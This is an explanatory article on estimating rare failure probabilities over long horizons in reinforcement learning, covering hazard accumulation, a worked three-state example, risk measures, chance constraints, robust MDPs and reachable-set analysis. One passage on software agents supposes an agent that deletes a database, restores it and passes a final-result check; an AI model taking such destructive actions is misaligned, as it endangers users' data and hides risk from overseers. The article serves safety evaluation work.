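# Estimating rare failures over long horizons in reinforcement learning, and where worst-case analysis misleads

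## How small failure risks add up over a long run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The method has produced controllers for walking robots, programs that play games, and language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Such an agent may fail so rarely that its developers never see it happen, yet be almost certain to fail if it runs for long enough.

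### The basic terms

Researchers usually describe the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. At each time step, the agent chooses an action using its policy, a rule that is usually learned. Once the policy stops changing, the states form a Markov chain, in which each state leads to others with fixed probabilities. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent.

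The failure set contains the states or outcomes that count as failure, such as a robot on its side, a deleted database, or two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A run fails if it ever enters the set. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which failure counts. A failure probability means little without a horizon. For example, a car is much more likely to crash in the next ten years than in the next mile.

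Last comes the hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far.

### From one step to many

To survive T steps, a run must survive the first, then the second having survived the first, and so on. Multiplying those chances gives the probability of surviving them all, and the long-run failure probability is whatever is left over:

P(failure within T steps) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − h_T)

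Here h₁ is the hazard at step 1, h₂ the hazard at step 2, and so on. The steps need not be independent, because each hazard is conditional on surviving the earlier steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the same form for the reliability of language-model agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

If the hazard has the same value h at every step, the product collapses:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T ≈ 1 − exp(−hT)

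The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − h is very nearly −h when h is small.

Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, each with a hazard h of one in a million. In an hour it takes T = 36,000 steps, so hT is 0.036 and the chance of failure, 1 − e^(−hT), is about 3.5%. Over a day the chance is 58%, and over a week 99.8%. For short horizons, hT alone is a good approximation, as the hourly figures of 3.6% and 3.5% show. For the week, hT is about 6, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. The same formula gives the hazard needed to meet a given failure target. For this controller to have a 1% chance of failure in a year, the hazard would have to be about three in a hundred billion.

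A check that passes with high probability at every step therefore guarantees little about safety over the whole run. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) raise this problem with controllers that look only a moment ahead. When the noise has no upper limit, as with a Gaussian distribution, the small risk remaining at each moment accumulates.

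In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) use the physics term "metastable" for machines that look stable for long periods but eventually fail. Their simplest model is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, rolling down a slope that averages 8 degrees. On a perfectly even slope, the wheel rolls forever. When the slope is instead drawn at random for each step, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel is certain to stall eventually, after about 643,600 steps on average. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) extends this analysis to two-legged walkers controlled by neural network policies trained with reinforcement learning.

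### A three-state example

The following Markov chain is small enough to solve by hand, which gives a true answer for checking any estimation method. It has three states, and every run starts in the normal state.

| Present state | Chance of normal next | Chance of near-miss next | Chance of failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Near-miss | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

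Failure is permanent, and the only way into it is through a near-miss.

A run spends an average of 1,000 steps in the normal state before a near-miss, which lasts one step, so a full cycle averages 1,001 steps. One near-miss in 10,000 ends in failure, so the mean time to failure is 1,001 × 10,000, or 10,010,000 steps.

Byl and Tedrake use a more general recipe that works for any chain with a permanent failure state. The expected time from a state is one step, plus the expected time from wherever that step leads. Writing N for the normal state and M for the near-miss:

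N = 1 + 0.999N + 0.001M

M = 1 + 0.9999N

The expected time to failure is N = 10,010,000 steps for a run in normal operation and M = 10,009,000 steps for a run in a near-miss. The difference is only 1,000 steps because a run in a near-miss will almost certainly recover. Similarly, the spoked wheel's mean time to failure barely changes with its starting speed.

A surviving run spends about one step in 1,001 in a near-miss, and each near-miss step has a 0.0001 probability of failure. The average hazard is therefore almost exactly one in ten million per step, except on the first step, where it is zero because failure needs at least two steps. An episode of 1,000 steps fails with probability 0.0000998, or about 1 in 10,000. A deployment of 10 million steps, which lasts less than twelve days at ten steps a second, fails with a probability of about 63%.

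The policy is the same in both cases. A developer who ran a thousand test episodes would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and would then release a system more likely than not to fail within two weeks. In the same tests, the developer would see about a thousand near-misses, roughly one per episode.

About 63% of runs fail before they reach the mean time to failure, and half fail within the first 6.9 million steps, so the mean is not a period of safety.

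### Why the hazard varies

The average hazard in the example is one in ten million, but neither state has that hazard. The chance of failing at the next step is zero in the normal state and one in 10,000 in a near-miss, a thousand times the average. Wang and colleagues explicitly distinguish the hazard averaged over all runs that have survived so far from the hazard of one particular run given its own history. The average is enough for the accumulation formula, but identifying when a run is in danger requires that run's own hazard.

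In most real systems, each state has its own small probability of a rare event. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) model this in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. In one of their examples, a sudden gust of wind flips a robot on rugged terrain.

How long near-misses last matters as much as how often they begin. If near-misses in the three-state example lasted ten steps on average instead of one, with everything else the same, the mean time to failure would drop to 1,010,000 steps, about a tenth of its former value. Wang and colleagues make this point about language-model agents with a similar chain, whose states are clean, contaminated and failed. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if recovery is impossible, compared with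 about six in ten if a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of recovering. These parameters are invented, but the paper cites some evidence for the general pattern from SWE-agent, a coding system. Edits by the older model GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may come from hard tasks, which produce both the first failed edit and the later ones.

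Researchers still disagree about whether the hazard for language-model agents also changes simply because a run has gone on for a long time. The answer affects how far one can extrapolate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long humans take on a set of software and reasoning tasks and then tests AI agents on them. The constant failure rate fitted the agents' results roughly as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of under a minute.

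Ord later dropped the constant-hazard model, after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve with one more parameter, which lets the hazard rise or fall. The fitted hazard fell as tasks went on. If that is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts and worse on short ones, and anyone who needs high reliability is limited to short tasks.

However, a hazard that falls when many tasks are pooled may not be falling within any of them. If half of the tasks carry a hazard of 10% per step and the other half 1%, the pooled hazard starts at 5.5%. After 50 steps, almost no runs on the hard tasks have survived, so the pooled hazard falls to about 1.1% even though no task has become safer. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a METR-style curve, if it declines gently enough, is equally compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each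 task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between these explanations. When tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task tend to both succeed or both fail, and how often they do shows how much of the apparent fall in hazard comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Zhao applies this method to the earlier of two METR data releases and finds evidence against a constant or falling hazard for five frontier models. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. The argument also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for longer, which cannot be tested with these data.

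Human time may be the wrong measure of task length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models through 23,392 attempts at tasks ranging from under five minutes to over two hours. The average score, which included partial credit for unfinished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. It is hard to see how a single hazard per human-minute could produce both results. A constant h is still a reasonable starting assumption, but using it for a deployment far longer than any test needs justification.

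### Can it fail, how often, and how does it do on average?

People who ask whether a policy is safe may mean any of three questions, and each has a different answer in the three-state example.

The system can fail in two steps, going from normal to near-miss to failed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for such a path falsification. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances, such as gusts or careless pedestrians, that makes the system break its specification. One such sequence is enough to show that the system can fail, but a search that finds none rules out failure only if it covered every possible sequence.

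If a system fails in one episode in 10,000 and episodes are independent, about 63% of deployments lasting 10,000 episodes will include at least one failure. Corso and colleagues call estimating how often a system fails "failure probability estimation" and treat it as a separate task from falsification, which is the search for any failure. Estimating the probability requires a model of how likely each disturbance is, while falsification does not. An engineer with a poor model of the wind can still find a gust that topples the robot, but cannot tell how many robots will fall.

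Rare failures barely change the agent's average score. If it earns one point for every step it survives, it averages 999.95 points over a 1,000-step episode. Reinforcement learning usually optimises an average of this kind, often with later rewards discounted. A heavy penalty for failure helps only partly. A penalty of a million points lowers the true average by about 100 points per episode, but most batches of a thousand episodes contain no failure, so the measured average usually stays close to 1,000. Frank and colleagues built their learning method around this difficulty.

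*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) describes worst-case analysis as judging a system by the most harmful outcome that any allowed disturbance could cause, regardless of likelihood. If the analyst's model of the three-state example leaves out the transition from near-miss to failed, the analyst will judge a policy safe even though it fails in 63% of long deployments. If the model includes that transition, the analyst will assume that it happens at the first opportunity and report failure at step two, an event with a probability of one in ten million.

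## Choosing the failure event, the horizon and the measure of risk

Expressing a policy's risk as a single number requires first choosing what counts as failure, the unit of exposure, the horizon and the measure of risk. In the three-state example, changing only the measure changes the result for one deployment from about 0.00001 to 1.

### What counts as failure

Engineers often define failure more broadly than the event they fear. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk and treated a run as unsafe if the robot's base dropped below 0.67 metres, it tilted more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards, or its centre of pressure left the area marked out by its feet. A robot can tilt that far and recover, so the violation rate overstates the rate of falls, but it gives the engineers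 more events to count. If we counted near-misses as failures in the three-state example, the hazard would rise from one in ten million to about one in a thousand.

Sometimes failure depends on the whole run rather than on any single state. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, control a battery on a model power network, where failure means that the total overload on the lines over the run exceeds a budget. The state then has to include how much of the budget the run has already used.

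The same mistake by a software agent can be harmless or disastrous. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) ties the severity of a reasoning error to the action it leads to, and recommends measuring the whole trajectory as well as the final result. An agent that deletes a database, restores it from a backup and finishes its task would pass a check of the final result alone.

### Exposure and horizon

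Mestres and colleagues report the share of ten-second episodes that contain at least one violation. If that share were one in 10,000, the robot would fail about once every 28 hours of operation, and a thousand such robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would fail about 72,000 times a year. This conversion assumes that a long shift behaves like many short episodes, so it would miss a fault that takes a minute to develop.

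Safety targets from other industries need the same care. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, that allows a hazard of about three in a hundred trillion per decision. The paper also gives a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵ for SIL 4, the strictest level of an international standard for safety equipment. That figure is hard to use without knowing whether it applies per hour or per demand (each time the equipment has to act).

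The horizon should match the period someone cares about, such as the time between inspections or the life of a deployment. Training episodes are usually far shorter.

### Six measures of one system

The table applies six measures to the three-state example. The loss is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it survives.

| Measure | Definition | 1,000 steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any failure | Share of runs that ever enter the failure set | 0.0001 | 0.63 |
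| Expected number of failures | Average count, restarting after each failure | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| Expected discounted cost | Average loss, weighting a failure at step t by 0.99^t | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | Mean loss over the worst 5% of runs | 0.002 | 1 |
| Iterated CVaR | CVaR taken afresh at every step, working back from the end | 0.04 | 1 |
| Worst path | Loss on the worst possible run | 1 | 1 |

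The probability that a run fails and the expected number of failures per run are usually nearly equal while failures are rare, and differ once some runs fail more than once. If failures cluster, the two can differ even when few runs fail. For example, an agent that breaks a rule 100 times in one run out of a thousand averages 0.1 violations per run. An agent that breaks it once in each of 100 runs out of a thousand has the same average but fails in 100 times as many runs.

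### Why a limit on expected cost does not limit the probability of failure

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit. Suppose the limit is 1. One policy has a total cost of 0.9 in every run, a second has a cost of 90 in 1% of runs and zero otherwise, and a third has a cost of 1.01 in 89% of runs and zero otherwise. All three satisfy the constraint, with an expected cost of about 0.9, but their total cost exceeds 1 in 0%, 1% and 89% of runs respectively.

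*ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the expected cost may not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy takes two actions equally often, and its expected cost is exactly 0.5. If one unit of cost represented a crash, such a policy could crash in half of its runs.

Expected cost equals the probability of failure in the special case where a run incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters a permanent failure state, no cost at any other time, and there is no discounting. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) illustrates this case with blackouts and failed spacecraft landings.

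If a run can spend many steps in an unsafe state, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is stricter than the same limit on the probability of any violation. Mestres and colleagues prove that keeping the expected number at or below 0.01 per episode also keeps the probability at or below 1%, but the converse does not hold. A robot that falls in one episode out of a thousand and then lies on the floor for 250 steps averages 0.25 unsafe steps per episode, which exceeds the first limit even though its failure probability is only a tenth of what the second allows. Mestres and colleagues still trained with the limit on the expected number because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because a single yes or no per episode gives the learning algorithm so little information.

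Lu and Yi measured how much this substitution lowers the return. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative cost exceeds a budget d is at most its expected value divided by d. Keeping the expected cost at or below 0.045 therefore guarantees at most a 15% chance of exceeding a budget of 0.3. In the battery problem, this stricter condition lowered the best achievable return only from 4.464 to 4.455. In a synthetic problem with eight decisions, the policies selected under the stricter condition earned about 11% less than the best policy that met the probability limit.

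### How discounting hides late failures

Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly multiply a reward or cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure is weighted by 0.37 at step 100, 0.007 at step 500, and 0.00004 at step 1,000.

The three-state example is certain to fail eventually, yet its expected discounted cost over an unlimited run is 0.0000098. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets such a number as exactly the probability of failure during a run that ends at random, with chance 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 steps. Raising the average to 10 million steps requires γ = 0.9999999, and the example then fails with a probability of 50%. The probability is 63% for a fixed run of 10 million steps, which is higher because many of the random runs end early.

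*ProSh* notes that developers often discount costs less steeply than rewards. This gives later failures more weight, but the weight still becomes negligible over a long enough horizon. With a discount factor of 0.999, a failure at step 1,000 has a weight of 0.37, but one at step 10,000 has a weight of 0.00005.

Discounting also weakens the guarantee that Mestres and colleagues derive from expected cost. Their humanoid policy acts 50 times a second, so a 10-second episode has 500 steps. With a discount of 0.99, their formula turns a nominal 1% limit on violations into a guaranteed limit of only about 30%. For their drone, which acts 100 times a second, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. They also provide a tighter nominal limit that restores the original guarantee but rejects more safe policies.

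### Chance constraints and the truncated horizon

A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget. In the discounted version that Lu and Yi study, it reads

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + ⋯ ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where c_t is the cost at step t, between 0 and 1, d is the budget and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. The sum never ends, but its tail is small. Everything from step H onwards adds at most γ^H/(1 − γ). To keep that below a tolerance a, it is enough to take

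H = log(1/((1 − γ)a)) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 and a = 0.01, H is log(10,000)/0.01 ≈ 921.03, which rounds up to 922 steps. Lu and Yi subtract a from the budget and check only the first H steps against what remains, so a run that passes cannot exceed the full budget later.

They then work backwards from step H, computing the probability of overspending for each combination of state, remaining budget and time. They round costs up and budgets down, so that rounding can only overstate the risk. When they estimate the transition probabilities from data, they use the most harmful values in a confidence set.

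The tolerance a is an amount of discounted cost and does not limit the probability of failing after step 922. A failure at step 1,000 with a cost of 1 adds only 0.00004 to the total. With a budget of 0.5 and a discount of 0.99, a single failure of that cost breaks the budget only if it happens by step 68. The three-state example would therefore have a violation probability of about 0.000007 over an unlimited run, even though it is certain to fail. Similarly, Lu and Yi's synthetic problem has a discount of 0.95 and a certificate that covers 217 steps, but a visit to the bad state counts as a violation only if it happens by step 13.

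Discounting may suit an overload whose importance fades with time. For a robot that might fall or a car that might crash, the analyst should drop the discount and set an explicit horizon. The formula for H can't supply one, since H grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) limits the probability of any failure over a finite horizon. It enlarges the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary constrained decision process.

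Lu and Yi prove that finding an exactly optimal deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard in their discounted setting, even when the transitions are known and deterministic. Risk estimation only requires evaluating one fixed policy, which is much easier.

A chance constraint also relies on the assumed probabilities being right. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) describes a version that applies the limit to every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one. The limit then holds for the real system if the real distribution lies within that distance.

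### Measures of the worst outcomes

When failure is yes or no, CVaR gives no information beyond the failure probability p. Over the worst fraction α of runs, it equals p/α if p is less than α, and 1 otherwise. CVaR is useful when failures differ in severity. Suppose one software agent does 10 units of damage in one run out of 100, and another does 10,000 units in one run out of 100,000. The expected damage per run is 0.1 units for both, but over the worst 0.1% of runs, the first averages 10 units and the second averages 100.

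In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained simulated cars to turn across traffic and merge onto a highway, using an adjustable risk setting, α. Lower values of α produced fewer collisions and slower manoeuvres. Raising the collision penalty instead, for example from 50 to 1,000, worked badly because the cars often did not attempt the manoeuvre. The values of α are not true percentiles, though. The researchers assume that returns are Gaussian, and their printed formula never gives a value more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, whereas the worst 1% of a Gaussian averages about 2.7 standard deviations below it.

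Iterated CVaR applies CVaR at every step, so the value of a state is its immediate reward plus the CVaR of the next state's value. At the 5% level in the three-state example, this multiplies the probability of each bad transition by 20, to 0.02 for a near-miss and 0.002 for a near-miss ending in failure. With these inflated probabilities, the mean time to failure falls from 10 million steps to 25,500.

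Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compare ordinary and iterated CVaR using two medical treatments. Each treatment has two stages. The chance of a setback at each stage is 5% for treatment A and 1% for treatment B, and a patient who has two setbacks dies.

| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Death (cost 1) | 0.25% | 0.01% |
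| Partial recovery | 9.5% (cost 0.4) | 1.98% (cost 0.5) |
| Full cure (cost 0) | 90.25% | 98.01% |

At the 2% level, ordinary CVaR is 0.475 for A and 0.5 for B, so it ranks A as safer even though A is 25 times as likely to kill the patient. Iterated CVaR is 0.5 for B but 1 for A, because a setback has a 5% chance at each stage and so fills the worst 2% of outcomes both times. Du and colleagues report this disagreement at the 5% level, but they miscalculated the ordinary CVaR of B there as 0.501. Death and partial recovery together make up only 1.99% of B's outcomes, so the worst 5% also includes cures. The correct value is 0.2, and both measures therefore rank B as safer at the 5% level.

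If doctors learned the outcome of treatment A all at once, its iterated CVaR would drop from 1 to 0.475, even though every patient's chances would be the same. This makes the iterated form hard to interpret, as Rojas and Lee (2025) observe in *Ergodic Risk Measures*. Its advantage is time consistency, meaning that the agent does not reverse its ranking of two prospects merely because it has moved on a step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that, within a standard class of risk measures, only the expectation and the worst case are time-consistent and depend only on the probabilities of the final outcomes. The probability of failure has both properties because it is the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

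As α approaches zero, iterated CVaR becomes the worst-path criterion, which Du and colleagues call Worst Path RL. The learner then needs only the set of possible transitions, not their probabilities, but it still has to observe each one. The fatal transition in the three-state example takes about 10 million steps to appear on average, and until then a worst-path estimate based only on data would be 0 instead of 1.

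### Robots, vehicle fleets and software agents

For a single robot, a fall usually ends the run, so the natural measure is the probability of any fall between inspections. Expected violations are a practical substitute during training. Iterated CVaR suits cases where the system must be able to survive bad luck at any moment. Du and colleagues give the example of an unmanned helicopter that occasionally fails to carry out a command while people are working nearby.

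For a large fleet, the probability of at least one crash in a year is close to 1 and therefore uninformative. The expected number of crashes per fleet-year is more useful, and it can be summed across vehicles even when their failures are linked, but it doesn't show how linked they are. A thousand cars that each have an independent 1% chance of crashing in a year average ten crashes, and so does a fleet of the same size with a 1% chance that a faulty update crashes every car. CVaR, here the average over the worst 1% of years, is about 19 crashes for the first fleet and 1,000 for the second, so it is worth reporting alongside the expected number.

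Software agents' failures vary the most in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* approximates risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and warns that most failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. Average severity measured in tests may therefore miss the few catastrophic failures that contribute most to the true average. Estimating a separate probability for each class of irreversible action over the whole deployment avoids counting lost formatting together with lost databases. The worst path helps little in comparing such agents, because a language model that samples from its full output distribution gives some probability to almost any command, so two agents with the same permissions have the same worst path. The worst path is more useful for deciding which permissions to grant.

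## Running a worst-case analysis and seeing when it overstates risk

The worst path can include any possible event, however unlikely. Most worst-case methods are less extreme, because the analyst first limits what can go wrong and then looks for the greatest harm within that limit. Robust Markov decision processes assume a limit on the errors in a system's transition probabilities. Reachable-set analysis assumes a limit on the size of disturbances, and suits systems that move through continuous space, such as robots and aircraft.

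### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and a policy that does well under the estimates may do badly under slightly different values. A robust Markov decision process therefore replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set of all the transition probabilities the analyst considers plausible. For example, the set might let each probability differ from its estimate by up to 0.01.

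The analysis then works like a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary adversary picks the member of the uncertainty set that gives this policy the lowest return. To assess an existing policy, the analyst keeps it fixed and computes only the adversary's choice.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for a general uncertainty set, it is NP-hard to decide even whether the adversary can push a fixed policy's return below a given level, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof reduces a routing problem to this one. The agent earns a point whenever it is in its starting state, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The adversary's best possible outcome is a tour that visits every other state once before returning, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard.

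The difficulty comes from links between states, where a choice at one state restricts the choices at others. Rectangularity is the assumption that there are no such links, so the adversary can choose the transition probabilities at each state separately. (In a rectangle, likewise, any allowed width can go with any allowed height.) The adversary then has one small problem to solve per state, which leads to the robust Bellman equation:

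v(s) = max over π, min over P, of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)]

Here v(s) is the best worst-case return from state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′, r is the reward and γ is the discount. An algorithm can start from any guess for v, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as the new v and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

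Risk estimation needs only a simpler version. The policy is fixed, and the adversary maximises the chance of failure:

Fₙ(s) = max over p in 𝒫(s) of Σₛ′ p(s′) Fₙ₋₁(s′)

Fₙ(s) is the worst-case chance of failing within n steps from state s, and 𝒫(s) is the set of transition probabilities allowed there. Fₙ is 1 in the failure set for every n, and F₀ is 0 everywhere else.

Rectangularity makes the analysis pessimistic when one unknown quantity affects many states. Suppose a robot's engineers do not know how slippery the floor is. A slippery floor is dangerous when the robot brakes, and a sticky one is dangerous when it slides a foot forward. A rectangular set allows the floor to be slippery when the robot brakes and sticky when it slides its foot, even if the floor is the same material throughout.

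If conditions can change from step to step, a rectangular set doesn't overstate the risk. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that an adversary that sees the current state and chooses again at every step does exactly as much harm to a fixed policy as one that chooses once from the rectangular version of the set. A rectangular set may therefore be reasonable for gusts or traffic, but it is too pessimistic for a floor, which stays the same from step to step.

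### The three-state example with an error band

Suppose the analyst's estimates for the three-state example are exactly right, but they allow an error of ±0.01 in every transition probability with a nonzero estimate. The adversary then raises the chance of a near-miss from 0.001 to 0.011, and the chance that a near-miss ends in failure from 0.0001 to 0.0101.

With one step left, the worst-case chance of failure is 0 from the normal state and 0.0101 from a near-miss. With two steps left, the worst-case chance from the normal state is 0.011 × 0.0101, or about 0.00011. Repeating the calculation up to 1,000 steps gives 10.4%, compared with a true chance of 0.01%.

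The worst-case estimate is about a thousand times too high because failure requires two unlikely events in a row, and the adversary applies the full error to both probabilities. This multiplies the first probability by 11 and the second by 101.

An error of 0.01 is small for a common transition but very large for a rare one. If the band were plus or minus half of each estimate, the worst case would be only 0.022%. However, the data may not justify such a narrow band. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that holds for any true probability, a 95% confidence band of plus or minus 0.01 for the fatal transition requires about 18,000 observed near-misses, or about 18 million steps of running the system.

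The band can also hide real differences between policies. A second policy that made the fatal transition ten times rarer would have a tenth of the first policy's true risk, but its worst-case risk would be 10.3%, compared with 10.4% for the first.

Transitions with an estimated probability of zero matter even more. If the band also applies to them, the adversary can send the system straight from normal to failed with probability 0.01 per step, which raises the worst-case chance of failure in an episode to 99.996%.

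### Giving the adversary less freedom

Researchers have tried to make these analyses less pessimistic by linking the errors at different states or by restricting the adversary in other ways. The table shows the effect of several such restrictions on the three-state example.

| What the adversary may change | Worst-case chance of failure in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% |
| Each transition, by up to half its estimate | 0.022% |
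| One state, by up to 0.01, at a single step of the run | 0.64% |
| One state, by up to 0.01, throughout the run | 1.0% |
| Each transition, by a factor of up to 20 | 3.8% |
| Both states, with a combined error of up to 0.01 | 5.6% |
| Both states, by up to 0.01 each | 10.4% |
| Both states, including transitions estimated at zero | 99.996% |

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits how many states may depart from their estimates. In the three-state example, if only one state may depart, the adversary chooses the near-miss state, and the worst case is 1.0%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a version that instead limits how many times the adversary may depart from the estimates during a run. If one departure is allowed, the adversary uses it at the first near-miss, and the worst case is 0.64%.

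The calculation stays manageable because the analyst only has to add the number of departures used so far to the state. A policy designed this way also has to know that number, but an agent normally sees the states it reaches and not the transition probabilities, so it can't count departures. Assessing a fixed policy avoids this problem, but the analyst still has to justify the limit on departures.

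Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit the combined error across all states. They liken a rectangular set to a box and their own set to a ball inside it. The corners of the box represent large errors in every transition at once, which they consider very unlikely. The ball's share of the box shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, and they conclude that rectangular sets are overly conservative.

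The difference in volume exaggerates how much the worst case changes, though. If each error adds its own small amount to the risk, replacing the box with the ball reduces the adversary's effect by a factor of at most the square root of the number of errors. For 100 errors, that factor is at most 10, even though the ball fills less than 10⁻⁶⁹ of the box. In the three-state example, measuring the combined error as the square root of the sum of the squares roughly halves the worst case, to 5.6%.

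To find the worst case in the ball, Kumar and colleagues treat the ball as a collection of boxes, each of which divides the total error differently between states and actions. Within any one box, the adversary does best by shifting probability from the same good outcomes to the same bad ones in every state and action, though by varying amounts. They argue that the standard proof of NP-hardness does not apply to ball-shaped sets. However, their method assumes that the errors are too small to make any probability negative. An error of 0.01 in a transition with a probability of 0.001 breaks that assumption, so the method suits rare transitions only when the estimates are already very precise.

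Some ways of linking uncertainty across states do not make the worst case less pessimistic. In an r-rectangular set, the transition probabilities throughout the model are mixtures of a few uncertain distributions, with known weights. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that if the reward does not depend on the next state, a fixed policy's worst-case return is the same as if the adversary could choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action.

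Risk measures can also restrict the adversary. Iterated CVaR at the 5% level is equivalent to a rectangular worst case with the factor of 20 shown in the table. Other risk measures replace the hard limit with a penalty that grows as the adversary moves away from the estimates.

### Reachable sets

For a system with continuous states, the analyst can find the set of states the system could reach after each step. The analyst starts with a set of initial states, applies every allowed disturbance to each one, and collects the results into the next reachable set, then repeats this for each step up to the horizon. If none of these sets contains a failure state, the system cannot fail within the horizon under the allowed disturbances.

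Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so software encloses each one in a simpler shape, such as a box. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describe how to do this for systems with neural network controllers. The software replaces each nonlinear part of the system's dynamics with simpler upper and lower bounds. It then combines these bounds with the neural network in an optimisation problem and solves for the lowest and highest possible next value of each state variable. Those values form a box that is certain to contain the true set.

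The box also contains states that the system cannot reach. The next step treats them as possible starting points, so the excess can build up. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. If the starting set is a square, the true reachable set is always a square of the same size. But an upright box around a tilted square is about 1.41 times as wide as the square, and the next step rotates that larger box. After eight steps, the system is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

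*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) measures this effect by comparing two ways of finding the states from which a system could fail. NNV 2.0, a tool that passes shapes from step to step, produced sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from a method that computes values on a fixed grid, and the ratio grew with the horizon. The grid method avoids the build-up, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so it suits only systems with few variables.

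*Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) describes other remedies, including dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, using tighter approximations, and choosing shapes that fit the true set better. These take more computation, especially over long horizons. In one test problem in *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), horizons of up to 2 time units needed at most 10 starting boxes and less than 0.31 seconds, while a horizon of 4 needed 56 boxes and about 20 seconds. Another problem showed only a modest increase.

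### An exact bound that is still far too pessimistic

Better computation can remove the wrapping effect, but even an exact reachable set may greatly overstate the risk. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, illustrate this with a system that has only one state variable:

x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + d(k)

At each step, the system keeps 99% of its current value and adds a random disturbance d, which averages zero and always lies between −1 and 1.

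If x is at least −100, its next value is at least 0.99 × (−100) − 1, which is −100. The states from −100 upwards therefore form a robust invariant set, meaning that no allowed disturbance can drive the system out of it, so a system that starts at zero never falls below −100. No higher limit is safe against every allowed sequence of disturbances, because x approaches −100 if every disturbance is −1. In that case, x reaches −63 after 100 steps and −98 after 400, and passes −99 at step 459.

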